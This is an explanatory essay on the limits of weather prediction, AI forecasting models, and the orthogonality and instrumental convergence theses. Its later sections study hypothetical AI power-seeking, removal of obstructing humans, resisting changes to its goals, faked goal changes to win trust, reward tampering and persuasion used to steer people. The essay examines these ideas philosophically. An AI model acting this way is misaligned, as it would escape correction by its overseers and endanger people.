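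In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that a fluid with motions of many sizes becomes unpredictable within a finite time, however small the initial error is. Small motions change quickly, so an error in one eddy soon spoils the forecast for a cloud, and later for a storm. In his model, with values chosen to resemble the atmosphere, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

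*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) uses simple arithmetic to show how weather forecasts can have a limit. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that with perfect observations its forecasts are good for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions, but errors in those motions double twice as fast, so the forecasts gain only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on, never exceeds 14 days.

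The sum is finite only if turnover gets fast enough as eddies get smaller, because an error spreads to motions twice as large in roughly the time an eddy takes to turn over. Aircraft measurements suggest that below about 400 kilometers, halving an eddy's size cuts this time to 63%, and a series that shrinks by that factor adds up to 2.7 times its first term. In larger motions, energy falls off more steeply as size decreases, and eddies of different sizes take about equally long to turn over. If that were true at all smaller sizes too, each halving would add the same number of days and the sum would have no limit.

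In *Predictability*, the talk that introduced the butterfly to the subject, Lorenz (1972) estimated that errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days, so halving them extends the forecast by about three days. Halving the errors in fine details, such as the positions of clouds, extends it by hours or less. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* objects that friction would damp out a real butterfly's flap, but treats this as a separate matter from the sensitivity of forecasts to small errors.

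No one has proved that the real equations have a finite prediction horizon. Palmer connected the question to a then-unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's AI agents solved that problem in September 2026 by showing that the equations can "blow up". But a flow that blows up doesn't show that errors in ordinary weather grow as Lorenz proposed, so the evidence for a finite horizon still comes mainly from simulations.

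In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig ran a detailed physics-based model several times from starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's usual measurement error. The squared differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. After two days they were doubling only about once a day, so the differences themselves were doubling about every two days.

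According to earlier work that Selz and Craig cite, the fast growth becomes dominant only when starting errors fall to about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits forecasts of storms and other regional weather. Better measurements can therefore still improve today's forecasts. Cutting errors tenfold offsets 3.3 doublings, which extends forecasts by between six and seven days. After that, each further reduction in error should extend them by less.

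### What AI models changed

Forecasters often call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the actual departures at 0.6 or higher. Physics-based forecasts gained about a day of useful range per decade. AI weather models train on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its present state, then repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one of these models, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* and found that its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days.

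Few experts expected AI to forecast the weather well by learning from past records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past records alone would take 10^30 years of data. AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, though they still have trouble with unprecedented extremes. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that the AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Forecasts therefore take much less computing, but they are still not useful months ahead.

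### A month-long forecast made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to look for a way past the two-week limit. They ran the model from the measured state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with what had happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They then made those changes and ran the model again, repeating the process hundreds of times.

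Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned the starting state against 32 days of weather, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting states were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere. They argued that no such starting states should exist if small errors ruin every forecast within two weeks. They also argued that small motions may affect large ones only weakly.

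Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Lorenz said in 1972 that a forecasting scheme that generally gave good results two weeks ahead would conclusively prove that such forecasts are possible. Vonich and Hakim's method is not such a scheme, and they say that finding the right starting states in real time remains an open problem.

The altered starting states might also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So the changes corrected some real errors in the starting states, but part of their effect was specific to GraphCast.

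In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and tuned GraphCast itself for each of 36 dates. This cut its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by tuning the starting state. A close fit to the known weather is therefore poor evidence that they had found the true starting state. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

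They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. With this filter, GraphCast's improvement fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The filter seems to keep more of the real corrections. However, it can't remove faults the two models share, and the test covered only ten days.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

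If there is a limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, tiny errors should grow very fast in an accurate model of it. Selz and Craig tested six AI models and a physics-based model with the same errors, reduced a thousandfold. In some of the AI models, the errors grew slowly from the start. In others, they grew quickly, but as evenly spread noise rather than in the rainy areas where real errors grow. In two of the models, this rapid growth disappeared when the researchers used a different kind of processor.

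Chen and colleagues tested four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Uncertainty about large weather patterns grew realistically in all four. At a scale of 400 kilometers, uncertainty started near its maximum in three of the models. In the fourth, it started more than ten times too low and did not catch up. Both studies used a single starting date in June 2021.

Vonich and Hakim thought the missing error growth might reflect the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Its equations are known and produce the butterfly effect. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect.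 A network trained on the full detail had rapid error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

This result weakens the argument, based on AI models, that weather can be predicted further ahead, because a network trained on coarse data can lack the butterfly effect even when the system it imitates has it. The result also suggests that AI forecasts are so good because the network learns the average influence of small motions without propagating their errors.

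Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. Its useful range fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps, while small errors grew faster. This comparison is harder to interpret than the toy one, because a ten-day forecast takes 10 one-day steps but 240 one-hour steps, so the model's ordinary errors can add up over many more steps.

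Most estimates of how far ahead large weather patterns can be predicted fall between two weeks and a month. Even if the limit is a month, no forecaster could say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year. A forecaster could still give the odds, and Lorenz thought that weekly averages might be predictable further ahead than daily weather.

### Predicting people

Human lives may also be predictable only so far ahead, though nobody has equations for them. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. In the challenge, 160 teams received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected up to the time the child was nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance,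 whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether a parent had been laid off or had enrolled in job training.

The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variance in hardship and grades and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four pieces of information, including the mother's education, did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

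This suggests that most of what mattered was not in the data, or that there were too few families to learn it from. A more intelligent system couldn't recover missing facts from the same files, but it might collect better data. The challenge therefore shows how little the methods of the time could learn from those data, but it doesn't establish how much of a life depends on chance.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Human chess players were far below the limit of possible performance, but Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to it in these two tasks.

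The evidence on persuasion has gone against the broad version of this claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their exact prediction survives, since giving to charity is not clearly against the giver's interests. But it survives only because it is much narrower than a claim about persuasion in general.

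Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing contest. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. At the rate the models were improving, the institute expected them to match the superforecasters in about November 2026.

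If AI matched human forecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that it will become much better than them. How much better it could become depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance. If an event really has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who says so will still have an average Brier score of 0.09, and greater intelligence cannot improve that score without new information about the event.

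### What else progress needs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested applying a question from economics to such cases in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much output rises when a business adds one more worker or machine and keeps everything else the same. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project waiting for an experiment may gain little from more thought.

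Amodei lists five things that can hold progress back. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few new measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead than people already can. Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change slow progress. Finally, physical laws, including those that limit computing, can't be broken.

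Despite the obstacles he lists, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because he thinks intelligence can find ways around most of them over time. It can design faster experiments, better instruments or a treatment that needs fewer trials. In weather forecasting, it could design cheaper sensors, which would extend forecasts by several days before further improvements brought smaller gains.

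### Steering without predicting

An agent that can't predict a system far ahead may still be able to control it. Suppose an object's distance from its intended path doubles every hour. If it starts one centimeter off, it will be 168 kilometers off after a day. But if a controller measures its position every hour and pushes it back to within a centimeter of the path, it will never be more than two centimeters off. The controller needs to predict only one hour ahead. Flight computers use this method to stabilize fighter jets that are too unstable for a pilot to control alone.

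An agent can also prepare for several outcomes. Palmer describes aid agencies that set a threshold probability of extreme weather in advance and send food and medicine as soon as the forecast exceeds it. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm in a disaster, it is worth doing whenever the chance of disaster is above 20%.

Another option is to replace the system with a more predictable one. A farmer with a heated greenhouse doesn't need to know when the frost will come. A ruler who jails every rival can predict the next election better than any superforecaster. The results on persuasion matter here because an AI that can change people's minds has less need to predict what they would have done otherwise.

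Control is also limited, because it requires frequent measurements, enough force and some idea of what each push will do. Lorenz noted that if a butterfly's flap can cause a tornado, another flap can prevent one, and nobody can tell in advance which effect a flap will have. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather with small, well-placed disturbances, but no one has managed it. People are harder to steer than a jet in one respect, because they may notice the attempt and resist it.

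## The paperclip maximizer: what the orthogonality thesis says

An agent's ability to predict and control events is separate from what it will use that ability for. Bostrom's best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only final goal is paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the example to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom wrote there that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence could easily surpass people at moral thinking, but that its designers would have to choose its original motivations.

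In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom generalizes this separation as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". The qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle" limit the claim.

### The wording

"Intelligence" is used here in an instrumental sense, so it covers means and not ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, compares this with how economists use the word "rational". Many philosophers would call a person irrational for wanting above all to count every blade of grass in the world. An economist would ask only whether the person's choices fit that aim. Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" is close to the economist's sense of "rational", but it also requires being good at getting what one wants.

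The term "final goal" excludes instrumental goals, such as a paperclip maximizer's interest in metallurgy. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's informal test for whether a system has a goal at all is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is probably among its goals.

"In principle" means that such an agent is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it might still be hard to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to make it intelligent.

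"More or less" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom gives three. A complicated goal takes memory, so an agent that can store only a thousand bits can't want each of a million objects to be in a particular place. The goal must also affect the agent's decisions, which takes some processing power. Storing the words "cure cancer" in a thermostat doesn't give it that goal, because the words don't affect what it does. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

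Armstrong excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less capable. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, because an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not act intelligently on any reasonable timescale. But he allows impossible goals, so an agent could spend its whole existence looking for a proof that a basic rule of logic is false.

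### One planner, two goals

An invented example shows why the thesis is plausible. A planning program has enough money for one project in a valley. It predicts what each project would produce, scores each prediction, and picks the project with the highest score. Its crude model of the valley leaves out the river's floods every spring.

| Project | Crude prediction: boxes of paperclips | Crude prediction: trees | Actual result: boxes of paperclips | Actual result: trees |
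|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory by the river | 900 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Factory on the hill | 700 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Wood by the river | 0 | 800 | 0 | 300 |
| Wood on the hill | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Suppose the program's score is the number of boxes of paperclips it makes. With the crude model, it builds the factory by the river and makes 200 boxes. If it learns about the floods and its predictions become accurate, it builds on the hill and makes 700.

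Now suppose we change the score to the number of trees. With the crude model, the program plants by the river and gets 300 trees. With the accurate model, it plants on the hill and gets 500. The same fact about the river helps with both goals. The program predicts and compares in the same way each time, and only the column it reads for the score is different.

This program has a separate place for its goal, so the thesis is trivially true of it. Armstrong points out that neural networks, evolved programs and people may not, so he doesn't rest his case on agents like this one. Some designs also accept only certain goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives the example of a computable version of AIXI. It can pursue a reward signal or something else in its own inputs, but it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.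 The thesis allows for such designs, because it requires only that some possible agent has a given goal.

### The size of the space of minds

Bostrom begins his own case by pointing out how similar people are. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were almost identical compared with the range of possible minds, even though the two people seem very different to us. A mind that evolution didn't produce wouldn't necessarily care about food, status or its own survival.

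Arbital argues that if a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that no mind has a certain property has that many chances to be false. However, a large number of possible minds doesn't guarantee that any of them has the property. One commenter on the article notes that there are infinitely many whole numbers, and none has two different prime factorizations. The same argument would suggest that some highly intelligent mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

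Arbital replies that a false belief and an odd desire have different effects. In the valley, a planner that made arithmetic mistakes would make worse predictions and get less of whatever it wanted, but one that wanted paperclips instead of trees would predict just as well. The size of the space of minds is therefore a reason not to assume that an AI will want what we want, but the argument depends mainly on prediction being independent of goals.

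### Hume, and what follows if he was wrong

The philosopher David Hume gave a reason for this independence in the eighteenth century. He thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Knowing that it is sunny will lead us to go out only if we like sunshine or want something else that going out would bring. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

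If he was right, the thesis is safe from what Danaher calls the motivating belief objection, which says that some true beliefs, perhaps about what is morally right, motivate anyone who holds them. A more intelligent agent has more true beliefs, so it would eventually acquire those beliefs and the motives that come with them.

Many philosophers think that Hume was wrong. Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even so.

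An agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A smoker can sincerely believe that smoking is bad, feel some motivation to stop, and still light another cigarette. Danaher expects a firm believer in moral facts to reply that moral beliefs are the beliefs most likely to override such a desire.

An agent might also be extremely intelligent and never acquire the motivating beliefs. Danaher finds this harder to answer, since Bostrom's kind of intelligence requires only the beliefs that help an agent get what it wants. But a superintelligence with better social skills than people would need to know a great deal about morality, if only to predict what people would praise or resent. A defender of Bostrom has to say that it could make these predictions without holding the sort of belief that motivates. Arbital takes that view, and argues that a paperclip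 maximizer could predict everything we will say about right and wrong while evaluating each action only by its effect on the number of paperclips.

The third possibility is a system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher has trouble imagining one. A program that looks up every move in a proof of checkers may be a modest example. It never loses and has little we would call a belief, though it can only play checkers.

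Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think that some desires are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though the agony will matter to him as much as it would to anybody when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, for example when finding the best surgeon, negotiating the price and scheduling the operation for a Tuesday.

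A trader could exploit the man's preferences. On Monday he would pay a little to exchange the mild pain on Wednesday for the agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to change it back. The trader could charge him for both exchanges and leave him with the pain he had at the start. Bostrom discusses similar traps for people with inconsistent beliefs, and says that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a trader has little reason to fix the inconsistency. The paperclip maximizer's goal may seem sillier to us than the man's, but a trader couldn't exploit it in this way because it wants the same thing every day.

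Danaher has some sympathy for a version of the motivating belief objection. He still concludes that we should proceed for now as if the thesis were true, because the philosophy is so uncertain and the possible harm so great.

### Armstrong's defense

Armstrong tries to avoid the dispute about moral beliefs by asking which systems could exist or be built. He defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from the goals he excludes. He leaves out low intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider.

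1. **Agents that could exist.** AIXI would pursue any goal that a reward signal can measure, but no real computer can run it. Armstrong imagines giving an agent like AIXI the task of designing the best possible real-world agent for some goal. The designer is impossible, but the agent it designs is not.
2. **AI at the human level.** If people can build such an AI at all, they can presumably give it goals that some human has had, and those already range from a saint's to a serial killer's. They could go further by using goals that people pursue only as means. With a gun to their head, a person will work hard at almost any task and be no less intelligent for it. A designer could combine the one who threatens and the one who obeys in a single system.
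3. **AI above the human level.** Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if people did various things. We could connect it to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. That AI would ask about the results of each plan and choose the one with the most paperclips, so the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

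The first step is the most convincing. Anyone who denies it for a particular goal has to accept, among other things, that a rich human society could not pursue that goal effectively even if it badly wanted to. Armstrong thinks this goes against everything we know about human nature.

The third step works only if the oracle answers honestly. Someone who believes that every superintelligence would become kind could object that the oracle would refuse to help, or would lie. Armstrong replies that nobody could then build a superintelligence that simply answers questions, which seems a strange limit on engineering. A weather model's forecast is as useful to a general planning an invasion as it is to a farmer, but a weather model is far from being a superintelligence, so it isn't much evidence about what one would do.

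Armstrong separates two claims an opponent of the thesis might make. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence people could design would end up with one of a few goals. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no such superintelligence could have goals from some large categories. For convergence to be true, it would have to happen even when designers knew about it and did their best to prevent it. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness, and that for agents we could build, they make the thesis more likely but don't prove it.

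### In any environment?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two readings of Bostrom's claim. The weak reading is that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any goal in at least one environment. The strong reading is that it could do so in every environment. They accept the weak reading and offer a counterexample to the strong one.

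Their counterexample concerns promises. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can make 100 boxes of paperclips if Alice helps and 50 if she doesn't. It promises her enough wire for 10 boxes in return for her help. Once she has helped, it would get more paperclips by keeping the wire. Alice expects it to do that and refuses to help, so it makes only 50 boxes.

Now suppose the maximizer can rewrite its own goal in a way that Alice can check. It makes every broken promise count as a loss of 20 boxes. Keeping the wire would now gain it 10 boxes but count as a loss of 20, so it will hand it over. Alice sees this and helps, and the AI ends up with 90 boxes. It gets more paperclips by ceasing to be a pure paperclip maximizer, and it needs a fair amount of intelligence to work this out. In such an environment, a very intelligent agent might not keep a simple goal for long.

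Miller and his co-authors describe an extreme case of this, in which many equally advanced agents compete for resources and die if they fall slightly behind. Each does better if its goal gives a little more weight to being a good ally or a frightening enemy. Unless the agents agree to stop, these aims almost entirely replace their original goals. However, changing its goal helps an agent only if others can observe the goal. An agent that could fake the change would serve its original goal even better.

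The counterexample doesn't apply to an agent that is much more powerful than all the others, because it doesn't need anyone's trust. Miller and colleagues say that the full thesis holds for such an agent, which is the kind that people who worry about superintelligence tend to have in mind. The counterexample could still matter earlier, while people could switch the agent off.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, also appeals to competition. Its author grants that a mind with an absurd goal is logically possible, but expects that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals naturally involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will have the advantage. The likely result would be minds that pursue intelligence itself, rather than human morality or paperclips. This claim is about which agents would survive,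 so both it and Bostrom's thesis could be correct.

### No harder than any other goal?

Arbital's article contains a stronger claim about how hard such agents are to build. In its example, rich aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we wouldn't forget to eat or do research in the meantime. The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent would do the same without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that pursuing paperclips for their own sake is no harder than pursuing them for the money, and that the agent needs no extra complexity and no blind spot about how pointless its goal is.

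Some goals are hard to achieve even for someone who is paid to pursue them, and no payment would help us make the number of apples on a table both odd and even. The strong form of the thesis allows for that, since it covers only difficulties that come from having a goal, not from achieving it. It would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximizer had to be bad at thinking about itself in order to keep its goal.

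The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high. In comments on the article, he suggested several reasons why some goals might be harder for an agent to pursue than others. An agent may find it easier to pursue something in its own inputs than something in the outside world. It may also have to work to stop parts of itself from pursuing their own growth, and an agent that wanted only to grow could do less of this. Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be among the harder goals, so a failure of the thesis would probably be bad news.

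A small handicap might not matter much. Christiano imagined two projects in a race, each with productivity that varies randomly by about a factor of two. If one was 5% less productive, it would still win about 48% of the time. But if one goal made an agent a thousand times less efficient than another goal would, agents with that goal could exist but would hardly ever matter.

### Possible, likely and hostile

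The word "orthogonal" has caused some of the confusion about the thesis. In geometry it means "at right angles", and statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", so a reader could conclude that intelligent agents are equally likely to have any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though a comment may have influenced them. The samples are too small to show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that people who know the thesis disagree about what it means.

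Computer files illustrate the difference. A disk can hold any sequence of a million bits, and almost all such sequences are noise. But the files on real disks are mostly photographs, documents and programs, because people put them there for a reason. Similarly, the goals of real AI systems will depend on who builds them, how, and for what purpose. The post argues that this might make friendly goals common, because nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, and building one may be no harder than building any other kind.

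Bostrom himself expects some goals to be more likely than others. He wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human values. That is a prediction about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the thesis. (Experiments on trained language models are better evidence about which goals are easy to instill.)

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper, calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This explains well why animals' abilities and values fit together, but an engineer can build a planner without giving it an animal's needs. An ability that evolved for one purpose can also serve another, as when people collect stamps using an ability to reason that evolved for dealing with food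 and rivals.

The thesis also doesn't imply that AI will be hostile. It allows for a kind superintelligence for the same reason it allows for a paperclip maximizer, and it is compatible with the existence of objective moral facts. Even MIRI, which expects a superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, argues for the danger separately. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists as distinct points that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

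### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom needs a second thesis, instrumental convergence, to argue that an agent with a strange goal could be dangerous. According to this thesis, some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that we can expect most intelligent agents to pursue them. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these instrumental goals to refueling, which almost all drivers need to do, whatever their destination.

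Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The planner in the valley would want a map of the floods and a larger budget whether its final goal was paperclips or trees. If people stood in the way, it could have a reason to remove them even if it bore them no ill will.

An agent with a modest goal might still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might use more and more resources to check. This depends on the agent having nothing better to do and the extra checks having no downside. He also says that an agent may not need to be more intelligent itself if it has good advisers, and may gain nothing by trying to expand if its rivals have already taken all the resources.

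Tarsney breaks the argument that AI is dangerous into premises. The first is that agents with most possible final goals would seek power by default. The second, which relies on the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence doesn't remove this tendency. The third is that developers can't easily be sure that training has removed it. The fourth is that a superhuman agent that sought power would be catastrophic for humanity. A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and reject any of the other premises.

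Tarsney uses decision theory to examine only the claim about power, and finds some truth in it. Having more power is like having a key to more rooms. A key to rooms 1, 2 and 3 is at least as useful as a key to rooms 1 and 2, whatever we want from the rooms. But we can't say whether a key to rooms 1 and 2 is better than a key to rooms 3 and 4 until we know what we are looking for. Similarly, Tarsney proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting an agent that has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, which is like a key to every room.

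Others are more skeptical. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for danger needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis and that none of the leading defenses establishes that version. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that supporters have defined the thesis too vaguely to predict much. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the part about keeping the same final goal, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

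### An agent with many abilities

Bostrom's thesis refers to a "level" of intelligence, and he pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph. The thesis therefore seems to depend on a single scale of intelligence, in which case Kelly's examples of octopuses and squirrels would refute it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the graph is awkward because goals have no natural order either, and it isn't clear, for example, what should come between paperclips and trees.

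But the thesis doesn't need the graph. We can replace the level of intelligence with a profile, meaning a list of how good an agent is at each kind of task. The thesis then becomes:

> If an agent could have a certain profile of abilities, then an agent with more or less the same profile could have more or less any final goal.

Suppose one planner is excellent at predicting floods but poor at predicting soil, and another is the reverse. We may have no good way to say which is more intelligent, but we can still make either one score its plans by trees instead of paperclips without changing what it knows about rivers or soil. Bostrom also allows for uneven abilities when he says that a superintelligence might not be fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

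The exceptions also become more specific, because a goal may require particular abilities rather than a certain overall level of intelligence. An agent that can't tell a tree from a bush can't aim at trees in particular, however good it is at chess. An agent can't want people to be happy unless it can represent happiness.

The restatement makes it easier to state one objection, which is that some abilities might bring motives with them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that an agent might be unable to predict social behavior well without some real sense of social responsibility. If so, an agent with great social skill couldn't be completely indifferent to other people. Con artists show that a person can understand others well and still exploit them. But most con artists care about somebody, so their example doesn't settle whether a mind could have this skill and care about no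 one.

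## Whether a highly intelligent agent would give up a foolish goal

The orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to start with an absurd final goal, but the superintelligence might drop that goal after thinking about it. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. With some invented numbers, he expects it to reason like this:

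1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. If it keeps its goal, it will make a billion boxes of paperclips. If it switches, it will spend its time restoring wetlands and make a thousand boxes at most.
4. A billion is more than a thousand, so it keeps its goal.

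The maximizer may know more about ecosystems than any biologist and still reason this way. Anyone who expects it to give up its goal has to explain which step in that reasoning would change.

### Reasons to keep a goal and reasons to change it

The same reasoning works for almost any final goal, so Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to protect the goals they have. Suppose someone offers a parent a pill that replaces love for their children with an even greater love of stamps. The parent would be content after taking it, but refuses because they still love their children when they make the choice.

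The second step depends on the agent's design. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a new goal would change its behavior, so it keeps that goal. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present goal but doesn't foresee this effect, so it could change its goal by accident. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the goal it would have then, so it would adopt a goal that gives every outcome the highest score.

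An agent that tampers with its own paperclip counter may also seem to have abandoned its goal. Miller and colleagues think we would have been wrong about the goal. The agent wanted a high reading on the counter, and making paperclips was the easiest way to get one until it found that it could tamper with the counter.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goal on purpose:

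- Other agents can see its goals and judge it by them, as when the maximizer changed its goal to win Alice's trust.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and will treat it better or worse because of them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion.
- Part of its goal costs more to store than it is worth. Suppose a clause about platinum paperclips takes up memory that could help to make ten more boxes. If the clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and would then be worth a million boxes, it is worth only one box on average. The agent should delete it.

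Häggström gives an extreme example of the second situation. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximizer refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximizer obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer predicts that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

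This changes the prediction in step 3 but not the standard in step 2. The maximizer gives up its paperclip goal because it expects this to lead to more paperclips, and it would have kept the goal if the threat had been empty. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could also prepare for such threats by rewriting its goal in advance so that giving in to blackmail counts as an enormous loss, and letting potential blackmailers see that it has done so.

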